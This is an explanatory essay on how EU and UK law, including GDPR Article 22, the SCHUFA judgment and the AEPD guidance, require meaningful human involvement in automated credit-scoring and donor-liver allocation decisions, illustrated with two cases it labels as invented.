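# Human intervention as a safeguard against automated decisions in credit scoring and organ transplant allocation

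## How scores decide loans and donor organs, and where people can step in

Credit scoring means estimating from past payment records how likely an applicant is to fail to repay a loan. Organ allocation means choosing which patient on a waiting list should receive an organ from a particular donor. Both now rely largely on computed scores. A lender compares an applicant's score with a cutoff and then lends or refuses. A transplant service uses scores to rank its patients each time an organ becomes available. An automated decision is an outcome, produced by a computed score or rule, that has legal or similarly serious effects on a person.

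Lawmakers and doctors have tried to make automated decisions about loans and organs safer by keeping people involved. Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2019), in *The European Union general data protection regulation*, found that EU data protection law clearly favours keeping a human in the loop, at a time when governments and technology companies hoped to take people out of it. The phrase covers very different jobs. A bank employee who rereads a refused application after a complaint and a surgeon who turns down a liver are both in the loop, but they have different information and different power to change the outcome.

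### From payment records to a yes or no

A credit score is based on a person's payment record. Credit reference agencies collect these records from lenders, who report which accounts each customer holds, how much the customer owes and whether the payments arrived on time. When someone applies for a loan, the lender buys the applicant's record, or a score based on it, from an agency and adds what the applicant has said about income, housing and work.

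A statistical model then turns these facts into an estimated probability of default, the chance that the borrower will fall seriously behind within a fixed period. Three missed monthly payments within a year is a common definition. Analysts build the model from past borrowers whose outcomes they already know. The traditional method, logistic regression, gives each fact a weight and adds the weights up:

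ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Here p is the probability of default, and the left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of default. Each x is a fact about the applicant. For example, an unpaid debt counts as 1 if it is on file and 0 if it is not. Each w is the weight that analysts derived for the corresponding fact from the past data. Many lenders rescale the sum into a three-digit score that contains the same information, with higher numbers for safer borrowers.

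An estimate of 9% means that about nine in a hundred past borrowers with comparable records defaulted. Nobody can tell from that number whether this applicant will default. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), now the Information Commission, published draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM) in March 2026. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) lists the risk that a pattern that holds for much of the population may not hold for the individual.

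The lender still needs a cut-off, the risk of default above which it refuses a loan. In the simplest case, this is the risk at which the lender expects to break even. Suppose it earns £200 on a loan that the customer repays and loses £2,300 on one that defaults. If p is the probability of default, the lender breaks even where p × 2,300 = (1 − p) × 200, which gives p = 200 / 2,500, or 8%. Above that risk, it expects to lose money. Real lenders also move the cut-off for other reasons, such as to win more customers, and where to set it is a business choice that a model cannot make.

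Most lenders combine the cut-off with policy rules, fixed conditions that apply whatever the score. A lender may refuse anyone with a recent bankruptcy, or any loan whose repayments would take more than a set share of income. Some also set a referral band, a range of scores around the cut-off, and send applications within it to a person, usually called an underwriter. With a cut-off at 8%, a lender might refer everyone between 7.5% and 8.5%. No one reviews applications outside the band. *What does the UK GDPR say about automated decision-making and profiling?*, an older piece of ICO guidance, gives the example of an online loan decided without an underwriter. The website runs its algorithms and an automated credit search, and the applicant gets an immediate answer.

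### From the waiting list to an offer

Organ allocation has more stages, and clinicians are involved in several of them. In the UK's liver system, for example, a patient first goes through a transplant assessment. According to the British Liver Trust, a patient charity, the assessment is meant to confirm that a transplant is the best treatment, that the patient can recover from the operation and look after themselves afterwards, and that they are more likely to live at least five years with a transplant than without one. Doctors put patients who pass on the waiting list, and only listed patients are ranked.

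Scoring and matching happen together each time a suitable donor dies. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs the service, has matched livers to adults nationally since 2018, having previously matched them by region. Under its *National Liver Offering Scheme*, a computer calculates a Transplant Benefit Score (TBS) for the patients on the list and ranks them by the survival they are predicted to gain from the liver. The calculation combines facts about the donor, such as age and blood group, with facts about the patient, such as recent test results. The ranking is therefore new for every liver, and a patient who is fourth for one may be first or twentieth for the next.

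The service then offers the liver to the team treating the patient with the highest score. Specialist nurses, who also look after donors' families, used to handle these offers, but a central hub now does. If the team thinks the liver is suitable, they call the patient into hospital while the liver is on its way to the transplant centre, where doctors check it before operating. If the team declines, the service can offer the liver to another patient.

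The score applies to only some donor livers. The national scheme covers livers from donors who died after a brain injury (donation after brain death), about half of all donor livers according to the British Liver Trust. Livers from donors who died after their heart stopped go to the nearest transplant centre, where doctors decide who should have them. Children, people whose liver has suddenly failed and people who need several organs are on separate priority lists. The national scheme also ranks patients with less common conditions, known as variant syndromes, by how long they have waited rather than by predicted survival.

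Most national schemes have a simpler aim than the UK's and put the sickest patients first. The United States does this for livers with the Model for End-Stage Liver Disease (MELD), a score based on blood tests that estimates how urgently a patient needs a transplant.

### Formulas and learning systems

None of this requires artificial intelligence in the current sense of the term. The original MELD formula multiplies the logarithms of three blood results by fixed weights and adds the products to a constant, which a doctor could do on a pocket calculator. The TBS is a much longer statistical formula but is also fixed, and a logistic credit model does not change until analysts refit it. Some newer credit models use machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in past data with less guidance from analysts. The ICO mentions decision trees as one such technique for credit scores. It also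 says that a system can fall under the rules on automated decisions without using a complex algorithm.

A formula and a machine-learning system will both give a wrong answer if an entry on the file is false, and both can accurately predict something that is a poor basis for the decision. But machine-learning decisions can be harder to explain. With a logistic model, a reviewer can find the entry that led to an applicant's refusal and see how much it counted. The ICO warns that machine learning can make it hard for people to understand how an organisation reached a decision, and for the organisation itself to justify it.

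### The points at which a person can act

People can affect the outcome at four points, which loans and livers share even though the people and the procedures differ.

| Point of action | Loan | Donor liver |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the rule | Managers choose the model, the cut-off and the policy rules | Clinicians and officials choose the aim of the score and the facts that go into it |
| Supplying data or asking for an exception | Applicants, lenders and agencies supply the facts; an applicant can explain an unusual one | Transplant centres enter test results; a clinician can ask a panel to make an exception |
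| Confirming or overriding the output | An underwriter decides a referred application | The transplant team accepts or declines the offer |
| Reviewing on request | An employee looks again at a refusal | A panel looks again at an exception that it turned down |

An exception request is a clinician's application to a panel for a patient whom the standard criteria or score do not fit. An override is a person's decision to depart from the score or ranking, such as when an underwriter approves a loan for an applicant whose score fails to meet the cut-off. An underwriter or reviewer knows one file well but does not change the rule by deciding it, while the people who set the rule can help thousands at once but usually know none of them.

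These differences matter legally. A decision is solely automated when nobody has had any meaningful involvement in it. Under the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), also a draft, designing or building the system does not count as meaningful involvement, because that work happens long before any decision about a particular person. Merely entering the data does not count either. Someone has to be involved before the organisation applies the decision, while they can still change it. In one of the ICO's examples, a bank profiles its customers' spending and repayment history and decides automatically whether to offer them a higher credit limit, and an employee reviews a case only if the customer challenges the outcome. The ICO treats that decision as lacking meaningful human involvement.

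A decision based on an automated output is therefore a human one only if a person confirms or overrides the output before the decision is made, and has the authority, competence, information, time and independence to change it. A later review, however good, does not make an automated decision a human one.

### The rule in the EU and its replacement in the UK

In the EU, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects. Although worded as a right, it works in practice as a general prohibition with three exceptions, and the Irish Data Protection Commission presents it that way in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*. An organisation may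 take such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented.

Each exception requires safeguards. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. Where a law authorises the decision, that law must itself lay down suitable safeguards. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit reference agency's score is itself the decision when a lender draws strongly on it.

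The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. The new articles do not apply retroactively, as Erskine-Fox points out in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, so a refusal from January 2026 still falls under Article 22.

A UK organisation may now take most significant decisions by solely automated means without meeting one of the three exceptions, but it must give the person information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Inside Privacy, a law-firm blog, quotes the ICO as describing the change as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". A refused borrower can request human intervention under both regimes, so the practical difference for them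 is smaller than this description suggests. The lender gains more, because it no longer has to show that automation was necessary for the contract or that the applicant agreed to it.

Organ allocation does not benefit from the looser rule in the same way, because it relies on health data, which is a special category of personal data. Under Article 22B, a significant decision based even partly on such data may be solely automated only if the person has explicitly consented to the processing of all the data behind it, or if there is a substantial public interest and the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. Article 22 of the GDPR has a comparable limit. The ICO gives automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a significant effect, and it tells organisations to consider effects on a person's health too, including the allocation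 of medical interventions.

Neither text is entirely settled. The European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 in the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments. The campaign network EDRi thought the changes would weaken the article, and EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reported that a draft compromise between member states had dropped them. Member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Talks start once the European Parliament has agreed its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. Article 22 applies as it stands until the two sides pass an amendment. In the UK the articles are law, but the guidance on them is unfinished. In November 2026 the regulator, the Information Commission, still listed it as forthcoming in *AdTech 3.0*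 (2026).

### Two invented cases

Both of the following cases are invented.

A man applies online for a loan from a lender that refuses applicants whose estimated default risk is above 8%. The model estimates his risk at 9%, and the website refuses him within seconds. No employee sees the application. The credit reference agency still records one of his debts as open, although he has repaid it. In the formula above, a risk of 9% corresponds to a sum of −2.31 and the 8% limit to −2.44, so removing a false entry that adds more than 0.13 would bring him under the limit. If the open debt adds 0.30, his estimated risk without it would be 6.8%, and the lender would have accepted him. This is an error in the case, a wrong result for one person because a fact about them is false or missing.

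A woman with liver disease ranks fourth on the waiting list for a liver that has become available. Her file is accurate, but her illness has a feature that makes her likely to die sooner than her test results suggest. Her doctors know about this feature, but the score doesn't include it. If it did, she would have ranked first. The liver is offered to the patient at the top of the list, whose team accepts it, and no clinician compares the two patients at any stage. Correcting her file would not help her, because it contains no errors, and other patients with the same feature lose places for the same reason. This is a fault in the rule, meaning that a whole group gets a wrong result because of what the score measures, leaves out or is designed to achieve.

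## What counts as the decision: the score, the ranking or the final yes

People have a right to a human reviewer only if the decision about them was automated. When one company calculates a credit score and another grants the loan, it is not obvious which step counts as the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) answered that question on 7 December 2023 in case C-634/21, usually called SCHUFA after the German credit reference agency involved.

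### The refused loan and the agency's defence

In the CJEU case *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a lender had refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA described its method in broad terms and disclosed her score, which was 85.96% according to Nathan Genicot's *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023). It refused to disclose which facts it had used or how much each one counted, because it considered these trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its business customers made the decisions.

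OQ complained to Hesse's data protection commissioner in October 2018. The commissioner rejected her complaint in June 2020, and she appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. The court referred the case to the CJEU, asking whether a score is already an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

The CJEU held that Article 22(1) of the GDPR applies only if there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects.

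On the first condition, the Court noted that the GDPR does not define "decision". Under the recitals, which explain the regulation's purpose, a decision may include a measure, and the automatic refusal of an online credit application is one example. The Court concluded that the term was broad enough to cover the result of a creditworthiness calculation. The second condition was easily met because SCHUFA calculated its scores automatically. The Court considered only how SCHUFA produced the score, not what a bank employee might do with it later.

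The CJEU considered the lender's behaviour under the third condition. The Wiesbaden court had found that a bank almost always refuses the loan when the score is too low. The CJEU reasoned that a score with such a determining role significantly affects the applicant, whoever sends the refusal letter, and that producing the score was therefore itself an automated decision.

The Court also considered the consequences of treating the score as only a preparatory step. SCHUFA would then not be taking automated decisions and would not have to explain its scoring logic to applicants. The bank might have to explain its refusal, but it generally does not know how SCHUFA arrived at the score. Applicants would therefore have no right to an explanation from the company able to give one. The Court said this would leave a gap in legal protection and risk letting companies get around Article 22 by dividing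 the work between them.

The ruling still allows credit scores, but an agency whose score plays this role must qualify for one of the three exceptions in Article 22 and provide the safeguards that come with it, including human intervention.

### Should an agency answer for what its customers do?

The main objection is that SCHUFA's legal position now depends on other companies' behaviour. Genicot pointed out that the same score could be a decision when one bank uses it as its only criterion, and mere information when another weighs it against other facts. The agency has to tell people about automated decisions before it processes their data, when it may not yet know how a lender will use the score. Landlords, employers and insurers use credit scores too. In *Datenschutzrechtliche Grenzen für das „Scoring“*, an analysis for the think tank cep, Hoffmann (2023) added that the judgment doesn't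 settle when a score stops being decisive or how anyone could prove it.

SCHUFA immediately made use of this uncertainty. Tagesspiegel's *Automatisierte Entscheidung unzulässig* quotes the company as saying that most of its customers considered scores important but usually not the only deciding factor. Even if that is true, a lender can draw strongly on a score and still consider other factors, and the Wiesbaden court had found that low scores nearly always led to refusal.

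The best reply to the objection is that the agency designs its scores for decisions about contracts and sells them for that purpose. SCHUFA has around 10,000 business partners, according to *Neuer Schufa-Score*, an article on the German news site netzpolitik.org. It could require them by contract to say how they use its scores. It could also treat every score as a decision, which Genicot suggested as a general rule. He cited the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, under which agencies must disclose scores and the main factors that lowered them, whatever the scores are used for.

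One weakness of this reply is that a lender can change its cut-off overnight without telling the agency. But the two companies can negotiate who bears that risk, while a refused applicant has no say in the contract between them, so it seems fairer to leave the uncertainty with the companies.

### What followed in Germany

The case went back to Wiesbaden, where the court ruled in late 2025, seven years after OQ's complaint. According to IHK Saarland, a chamber of commerce that summarised the court's press release, the court held that general information about scoring was not enough. SCHUFA had to explain the procedures and principles it had actually applied to OQ, and the Hesse commissioner had to take action against SCHUFA but could choose how. The CJEU had meanwhile confirmed the right to an explanation in a case about an Austrian mobile phone company that refused a customer a contract because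 of her credit assessment. *Automatisierte Bonitätsbeurteilung* (2025), the CJEU's press release on that judgment, states that the explanation must allow the person to understand the automated decision and challenge it.

In 2023, four people asked SCHUFA how it had calculated their credit scores, and a higher regional court in Dresden later ordered SCHUFA to disclose how it weighted the main factors. Reuters' *Schufa erzielt am BGH Teilerfolg über Auskunftspflicht* (2026) reported that Germany's Federal Court of Justice set those judgments aside on 21 October 2026 and sent the cases back, because the Dresden court had not established whether the scores had harmed the claimants. But the Federal Court of Justice also made harm easier to prove. According to Berliner Zeitung's *Schufa-Urteil*, claimants need to show only that SCHUFA sent a company their score and that the company turned them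 down at around the same time. The courts will then presume that the score was decisive.

This matters because a refused customer cannot see how the bank reached its decision. *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, another netzpolitik.org article, describes how banks used to blame SCHUFA's score for a refusal, while SCHUFA replied that the bank had made the decision. The presumption makes it harder for them to shift responsibility in this way. The article also criticises the ruling because people can find out how the score is calculated only after they have lost a loan or a flat, which doesn't help those who want to check their score before applying.

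New legislation should fill part of that gap. The CJEU had left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether § 31 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act, the existing provision on scoring, could authorise SCHUFA's scores. A first attempt to replace § 31 failed in 2024 when the governing coalition collapsed. The replacement, § 37a, takes effect on 20 November 2026. According to inSüdthüringen's *Bundesgerichtshof*, agencies will have to disclose on request all the scores they calculated for a person in the previous twelve months, the data they used and the criteria that influenced the score most. Reuters reports that this right will not depend on a refusal. Mittelstand Cafe's *Kreditscoring ab 20. November 2026* (2026), a press release from a company that publishes guides to credit scoring, adds that scores may no longer use a person's age, sex, name, address or bank account transactions.

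Bitkom (2026), the German digital industry association, supported the aim of creating legal certainty after the SCHUFA judgment but said the draft had failed to achieve it. The judgment itself makes clear that a national law authorising automated scores must include at least the safeguards that apply to automated decisions based on contract or consent, including human intervention.

### Who has to provide the reviewer

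After the SCHUFA ruling, an applicant in the EU may have a right to human review at the lender, the agency, both or neither, depending on what the agency supplies and how the lender uses it.

| What happens to the application | Does the lender owe a reviewer? | Does the agency owe one? |
|---|---|---|
| The lender's system refuses everyone whose agency score is below a cut-off | Yes | Yes |
| An employee approves the refusals without assessing them | Yes | Yes |
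| An underwriter weighs the agency's score against other facts and often lends despite a low one | No | Probably not |
| The lender buys only the payment record, and its own model refuses the applicant automatically | Yes | No, but it must correct false entries |

The last row follows from the CJEU's judgment, which covers calculating a probability but not supplying the records used to calculate it.

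The two reviewers can also change different things. The man from the first section has a repaid debt that is still on file as open. If the agency calculated his score, its reviewer can correct the entry and recalculate, which helps him with every lender that later asks for his score. But the agency cannot give him the loan, and the lender may never learn that his score has changed. The lender's reviewer can look at his proof of repayment and approve the loan that day, but cannot correct the agency's file, so the next lender may refuse him for the same reason.

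The applicant therefore needs a review by both the lender and the credit agency, and a reviewer at either company who only refers him to the other doesn't help him. If he can ask only one, the lender is the better choice for this loan and the agency for his next one. The agency has to correct inaccurate data whether or not its score counts as a decision.

A borrower in the UK is in a weaker position against the agency than one in the EU. The CJEU's judgment came after Brexit, so it does not bind UK courts, although they may take it into account. The lender's duty to provide human intervention does not depend on the judgment, because it comes from the new UK articles.

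### A score among several factors

Most lenders look at more than a score, so it is hard to say how much influence the score must have to count as the decision. Suppose an underwriter refuses 97 out of 100 applicants with low scores. She might have refused most of them without seeing a score, because people with low scores often also have other debts or unstable incomes. A better test than her refusal rate is to change only the score in each file and ask whether she would have decided differently. If she would have approved most of the 97 with a better score, the lender draws strongly on the score.

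Only the lender can run that test, so the German presumption is useful. Under it, the agency must show that the score was not decisive, and the agency can at least ask the lender, its customer, for the evidence.

A score can also be decisive only for applicants who score low. Genicot described lenders that do not rely solely on the score but automatically refuse anyone below a threshold. Applicants above it still have to satisfy the lender on income and existing debts. The finding on which the CJEU relied was also about low scores and refusals, so it makes sense to ask whether the score was decisive for the person complaining rather than for the lender's customers in general.

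### Filters that remove people early

The same approach helps with filters. Suppose a lender receives 100 applications, and a policy rule refuses 40 of them because of a recent bankruptcy. An underwriter then reads the other 60 carefully. A claim by the lender that a person makes its lending decisions would be true only for those 60 applicants. The other 40 received a solely automated decision and did not benefit from the underwriter's review.

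It is harder to judge whether a filter that only sorts people is making a decision. From 2015 to 2020, the UK Home Office used a tool that sorted visa applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality. Officers looked more closely at applicants with a higher risk rating. Two civil society organisations challenged the tool as discriminatory (Palmiotto, 2024, *When Is a Decision Automated?*). The Home Office replied that the tool only allocated applications and did not decide them, but stopped using it in August 2020, before a court could hear the case.

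Officers still decided each application, so the tool was not a filter like the bankruptcy rule. If the rating had affected only which officer opened a file, it would be hard to call the rating a decision. If officers had treated a high rating as a reason to refuse, the case would look much more like SCHUFA. The tool's full details are still unknown, so it is impossible to say which description fits. Palmiotto argues that a legal test built around solely automated decisions misses most real systems, because they take over parts of the decision without fully replacing people. SCHUFA narrows that problem where an early output practically determines the result, but not where it only influences an official's judgement.

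### The patient in fourth place

The ranking of patients for a donor liver raises the same problem in a different form. In SCHUFA, the person with the low score was also refused credit. When a surgeon accepts a liver for the patient at the top of the list, the patient in fourth place receives neither the liver nor a refusal.

*Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), the allocation policy of NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT), shows how much the system determines before a surgeon is involved. For livers in the national scheme that reach the main adult waiting lists, an algorithm first picks one of two lists at random, with a 90% chance of selecting the list for chronic liver disease and liver cancer and a 10% chance of selecting the list for variant syndromes. If it selects the first list, it excludes everyone whose weight differs from the donor's by more than 20 kg. It then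 calculates a Transplant Benefit Score for each remaining patient from 16 facts about the patient and six about the donor, and ranks the patients within the rules on blood group. Staff offer the liver in that order.

The policy states that the algorithm "will automatically decide" which of the two lists to use. This wording describes how the system works but does not settle its legal status. The policy also makes the surgeon responsible for accepting or declining an organ, so a human makes a decision about the patient who gets the offer. The case of the woman in fourth place depends on whether there is a decision about her.

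There are good arguments that the ranking is itself a decision about the woman. No clinician compares her with the three patients above her. The surgeon who receives the offer considers only whether the liver suits the patient it names, and may accept it only for that patient, even if the surgeon knows about the woman and thinks she needs it more. Her own doctors only entered her test results, which the ICO does not count as meaningful involvement. If the ranking is only a preparatory step, nobody has made a decision about her, although the process may have deprived her of a transplant. The CJEU wanted to prevent a similar gap in legal protection in SCHUFA.

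A Dutch case supports this view. Biber (2024) reports in *Between Humans and Machines* that the Amsterdam Court of Appeal treated the automated assignment of rides to Uber and Ola drivers as automated decision-making. Allocating a donor liver, like assigning a ride, gives one person something that others then cannot have, and the stakes are far higher.

The main argument against this is that she has lost nothing that was hers. She stays on the waiting list and may come first for the next liver. If the three teams above her decline this one, she could still be offered it. The service passes over nearly everyone on the list each time it offers a liver, and it would be odd to say that it had made a separate decision against each of them. Mike (2026), in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, distinguishes not being selected on one occasion from being moved down in a way that changes a person's standing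 and future opportunities. He does not consider the former significant enough for Article 22.

The score leaves out a feature of the woman's illness, so the same formula ranks her too low each time, although missing any one liver may be bad luck. Mike also argues that a series of automated steps can fall under Article 22 because of their combined effect, even if no single step would. On that view, the repeated ranking is the decision about her, and the case for calling it automated is much stronger than it is for the allocation of any one liver.

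Her legal position may depend on how the donor died. If doctors at a transplant centre give a liver from a donor whose heart had stopped to another patient instead of her, people have made the decision.

### The stricter rules for health data

The answer matters a great deal because the ranking uses health data. An automated decision based on health data must meet one of the three ordinary exceptions, and Article 22(4) of the GDPR also requires either the person's explicit consent or a substantial public interest with a basis in law, along with suitable measures to protect the person's rights. Hospitals usually process health data on the ground that covers medical care, which Article 22(4) does not include.

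If the liver ranking is a solely automated decision, NHSBT must similarly rely on either explicit consent or a substantial public interest under Article 22B of the UK GDPR. Consent is an awkward basis because a patient who refuses to let the system process her test results cannot be ranked, and so loses her chance of a liver from the scheme. A law that authorises the ranking and sets out safeguards would be a firmer basis.

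If the ranking is not a solely automated decision, none of these extra conditions apply, although the general rules on health data still do. An allocation body therefore has a reason to argue that the surgeon makes the decision, much as SCHUFA argued that the bank did.

Credit scores raise this issue less often, and the new German law avoids it by banning health data from them, according to Mittelstand Cafe.

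Even if the woman had a right to human intervention, she would find it difficult to use. Transplant teams have 45 minutes to respond to an offer, and she does not know one has been made. Moving her up the list would also move someone else down, whereas a lender can reverse a refusal without displacing another borrower. A reviewer could help her only before a liver became available, by checking her data or reconsidering her priority on the list.

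## What makes a person's involvement meaningful

If an employee confirms every refusal that a lender's system proposes, the lender can claim that a person made the decisions. The claim holds only if the employee's involvement was meaningful. If it was, the applicant has no right under the special rules on automated decisions to ask for a reviewer.

### Where the definition comes from

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions "based solely on automated processing". The regulation does not mention meaningful involvement, so on a literal reading a single keystroke by an employee would take a decision outside the article. The EU's data protection authorities rejected that reading in their guidelines WP251, last revised in February 2018.

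*Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, guidance from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), quotes the main passage of WP251, which says that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". If an employee routinely applies computed profiles without any actual influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. WP251 contrasts this with a system that only recommends an outcome, which a person reviews together with other factors before deciding. Oversight has to come from someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. The organisation should also record the degree and stage of human involvement in its data protection impact assessment, a written study of the risks a system poses to people.

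Under Article 22A of the UK GDPR, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying that test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, but the article does not mention the person's competence or the time they have. A minister can make regulations on which cases count as meaningful involvement. Most of the detail therefore comes from the regulator's draft guidance, the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). UK lenders have had to apply the new test since February with only this draft to explain it. The ICO also plans a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, which will draw on the guidance.

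Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that make high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, stay alert to the risk of over-relying on it, and disregard or reverse its output. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing a person's creditworthiness. It does not name organ allocation, although the entry on eligibility for public healthcare services might cover it. It is also unclear whether a plain logistic formula counts as AI under the Act.

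Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it in an amending law. The Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* reports that the law was adopted on 29 June 2026. Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, which include credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus On AI* had reported that Parliament and the member states both wanted these dates.

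Complying with Article 14 of the AI Act does not establish that human involvement is meaningful under the GDPR. A lender could buy a system that lets its staff override every score, but give them only thirty seconds to review each file.

| Condition | WP251 | AEPD | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Power to change the decision | Power to alter the outcome | Authority to oversee; ability to reverse the output |
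| Competence | Required | Required, including knowledge of the system | Required, with training |
| Facts | All the relevant data | Data about the person, the system and whatever it left out | What the system can and cannot do |
| Time | Not mentioned | Enough for each decision | Not mentioned |
| Independence | Actual influence on the result | No pressure to agree | Awareness of over-reliance |
| Timing | Organisation records the stage | Before the decision takes effect | While the system is in use |

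The AEPD has the fullest list of requirements for meaningful involvement. None of the three texts sets a minimum standard, but a reviewer who completely lacks any one of these requirements can hardly change a wrong result in time.

### Authority to change the result

The AEPD gives the example of a prisoner who applies for parole. A report on the prisoner includes a computed risk of reoffending, and a judge makes the decision. A prison officer can change neither the prediction nor the decision, so the officer's part does not count as meaningful involvement.

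An outsider can test whether a reviewer has authority by asking the lender for recent cases in which someone in that position changed a result without needing permission. A lender would fail this test if its underwriters could only attach comments to a refusal, and the managers, who alone could approve the loan, never read them.

The person must also have authority over the decision at issue. A surgeon who can accept or decline a liver for the patient at the top of the list cannot do so for the patient in fourth place.

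### Competence

Reviewers need to be able to evaluate the decision and the factors behind it. To review an automated diagnosis, the AEPD would expect a health professional from the relevant specialty. It adds that general training may not be enough, because some decisions have peculiarities that reviewers learn only in the setting where the system is used.

To review a loan decision meaningfully, a person needs to understand both lending and the lender's model. An experienced underwriter may be good at judging whether an income is stable but not know that the model treats a short address history as a sign of risk. She would then have no reason to ask about previous addresses when an applicant has just moved back from abroad.

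A practical test is to give the reviewer a refused credit application and ask which facts lowered the score most and what evidence would change her mind. A call-centre employee fails this test if she can only read out the reason on the screen, such as "too much existing credit".

### Access to the relevant facts

The AEPD expects reviewers to be able to see the data about the person, how the organisation collected them, the data implicit in the model and the circumstances the system did not take into account. Reviewers should also be able to get any other information they consider necessary, and they need software that presents all this in a usable form.

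The circumstances that the system left out are often the most important. For example, a credit applicant's repaid debt may still be recorded as open. A reviewer who has only the credit reference agency's record sees the same false entry that the model used, so she has no reason to question the score. To find the error, she needs a source that the model did not have, such as a bank statement or a phone call to the applicant.

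An outsider can test a human review by taking a known error and asking whether the reviewer could have found it with the information available to her. A reviewer who sees only the credit agency's record fails this test if the error is a listed debt that no longer exists. She can still notice that the model gave too much weight to a small debt, so her review has some value.

### Time

The AEPD describes a reviewer who must oversee decisions on 100 reports of 100 pages each every day. She would have to read and analyse about 21 pages a minute for eight hours. The authority adds that reviewers often have other duties, which can make proper supervision impossible even when the number of files looks manageable.

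The same calculation works for a lender. Suppose three reviewers share 400 files in a 7.5-hour day. Together they have 1,350 minutes, or under three and a half minutes per file, even without breaks or interruptions. A reviewer could check a simple file with one doubtful entry in that time, but could not read three months of bank statements and call the applicant.

The test is whether the reviewers' available time, divided by the number of files, is enough for a careful review of each. If a careful review takes 15 minutes, the three reviewers can handle 90 files a day, and the lender would need 14 reviewers for all 400. It could also have the three review 90 files carefully and treat the other 310 as automated decisions, with the safeguards the law requires. Spreading the three reviewers across all 400 files and calling every decision human is the worst of these options for the applicants.

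### Independence

A reviewer with enough time and information may still be under pressure to agree with the system. The AEPD mentions organisations that discourage staff from questioning a system because the organisation has invested in it, limits on how many decisions a reviewer may dispute, and reviewers who suffer for disagreeing. It also warns that reviewers and their supervisors may defer to the system out of habit. It recommends checking the process continuously, in some cases with more than one person supervising.

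An outsider can test a reviewer's independence by comparing the consequences of agreeing with the model with those of overruling it. Suppose confirming a refusal takes one click, while reversing it takes a two-page form and counts against the reviewer if the borrower later defaults. A reviewer with a daily target would soon learn to confirm refusals. A lender that expects its staff to agree with the model in 98% of cases fails the test more plainly, because a reviewer who has already overruled the model in 2% of cases can no longer change a decision.

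A second reviewer helps only if the two reviewers work separately. A second reviewer who sees both the score and a colleague's agreement with it is under more pressure to agree than the first reviewer was.

### Reviewers who read only an AI-written summary

A lender with long files and little time may have a language model summarise each file for the reviewer. She then depends on the summary for any fact that might lead her to disagree with the score, even though nobody is pressing her to agree with it.

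Suppose the man with the repaid debt uploads 30 pages of bank statements, and the final repayment appears on page 19. The summary mentions one open debt and a regular income but leaves out the repayment. The reviewer reads the summary carefully and confirms the refusal. Her judgement was sound based on what she read, but she never saw the repayment, which could have changed her decision. Under WP251, she should have considered all the relevant data, including that repayment.

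If different models produce the score and the summary, a mistake in the score is less likely to recur in the summary, but the reviewer still cannot tell what the summary left out. A junior colleague's summary has the same weakness, though a colleague's omissions probably vary from file to file, while a single model could omit the same type of fact from thousands of files.

Summaries can still be useful, because no one can read 30 pages properly in three and a half minutes, and a summary that gives a page number for each statement lets a reviewer go straight to the entries that matter. A reviewer can use the summary to find her way around the file and still be independent, but not if she never opens the file, at least where it contains anything that could change the result. The lender can check whether its reviewers are independent by recording how often they open the original documents and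 by giving them test files whose summaries omit a decisive fact.

### Involvement before the decision takes effect

The review also has to come in time. The AEPD gives the example of people trying to board a flight, attend an event or enter a gym, who may be refused automatically before anyone can intervene.

Timestamps are the simplest test. If a lender emailed a refusal at 14:02 and an employee first opened the file the next morning, the involvement came too late, even if the employee then spent an hour on the file and approved the loan.

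### What an override rate can prove

How often reviewers change the result means little without the system's error rate. The number is easy to obtain, so regulators and journalists may be tempted to judge reviewers by it.

Suppose the system is wrong in 5% of cases and the three reviewers change 0.2% of results. In a five-day week they handle 2,000 files, of which 100 are wrong, and they change four. Even if all four changes are correct, they have corrected only 4% of the errors. In general:

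largest possible share of errors corrected = share of results changed / share of results that are wrong

To correct half of the errors, the reviewers would have to change at least 2.5% of results, more than twelve times as many as they do now.

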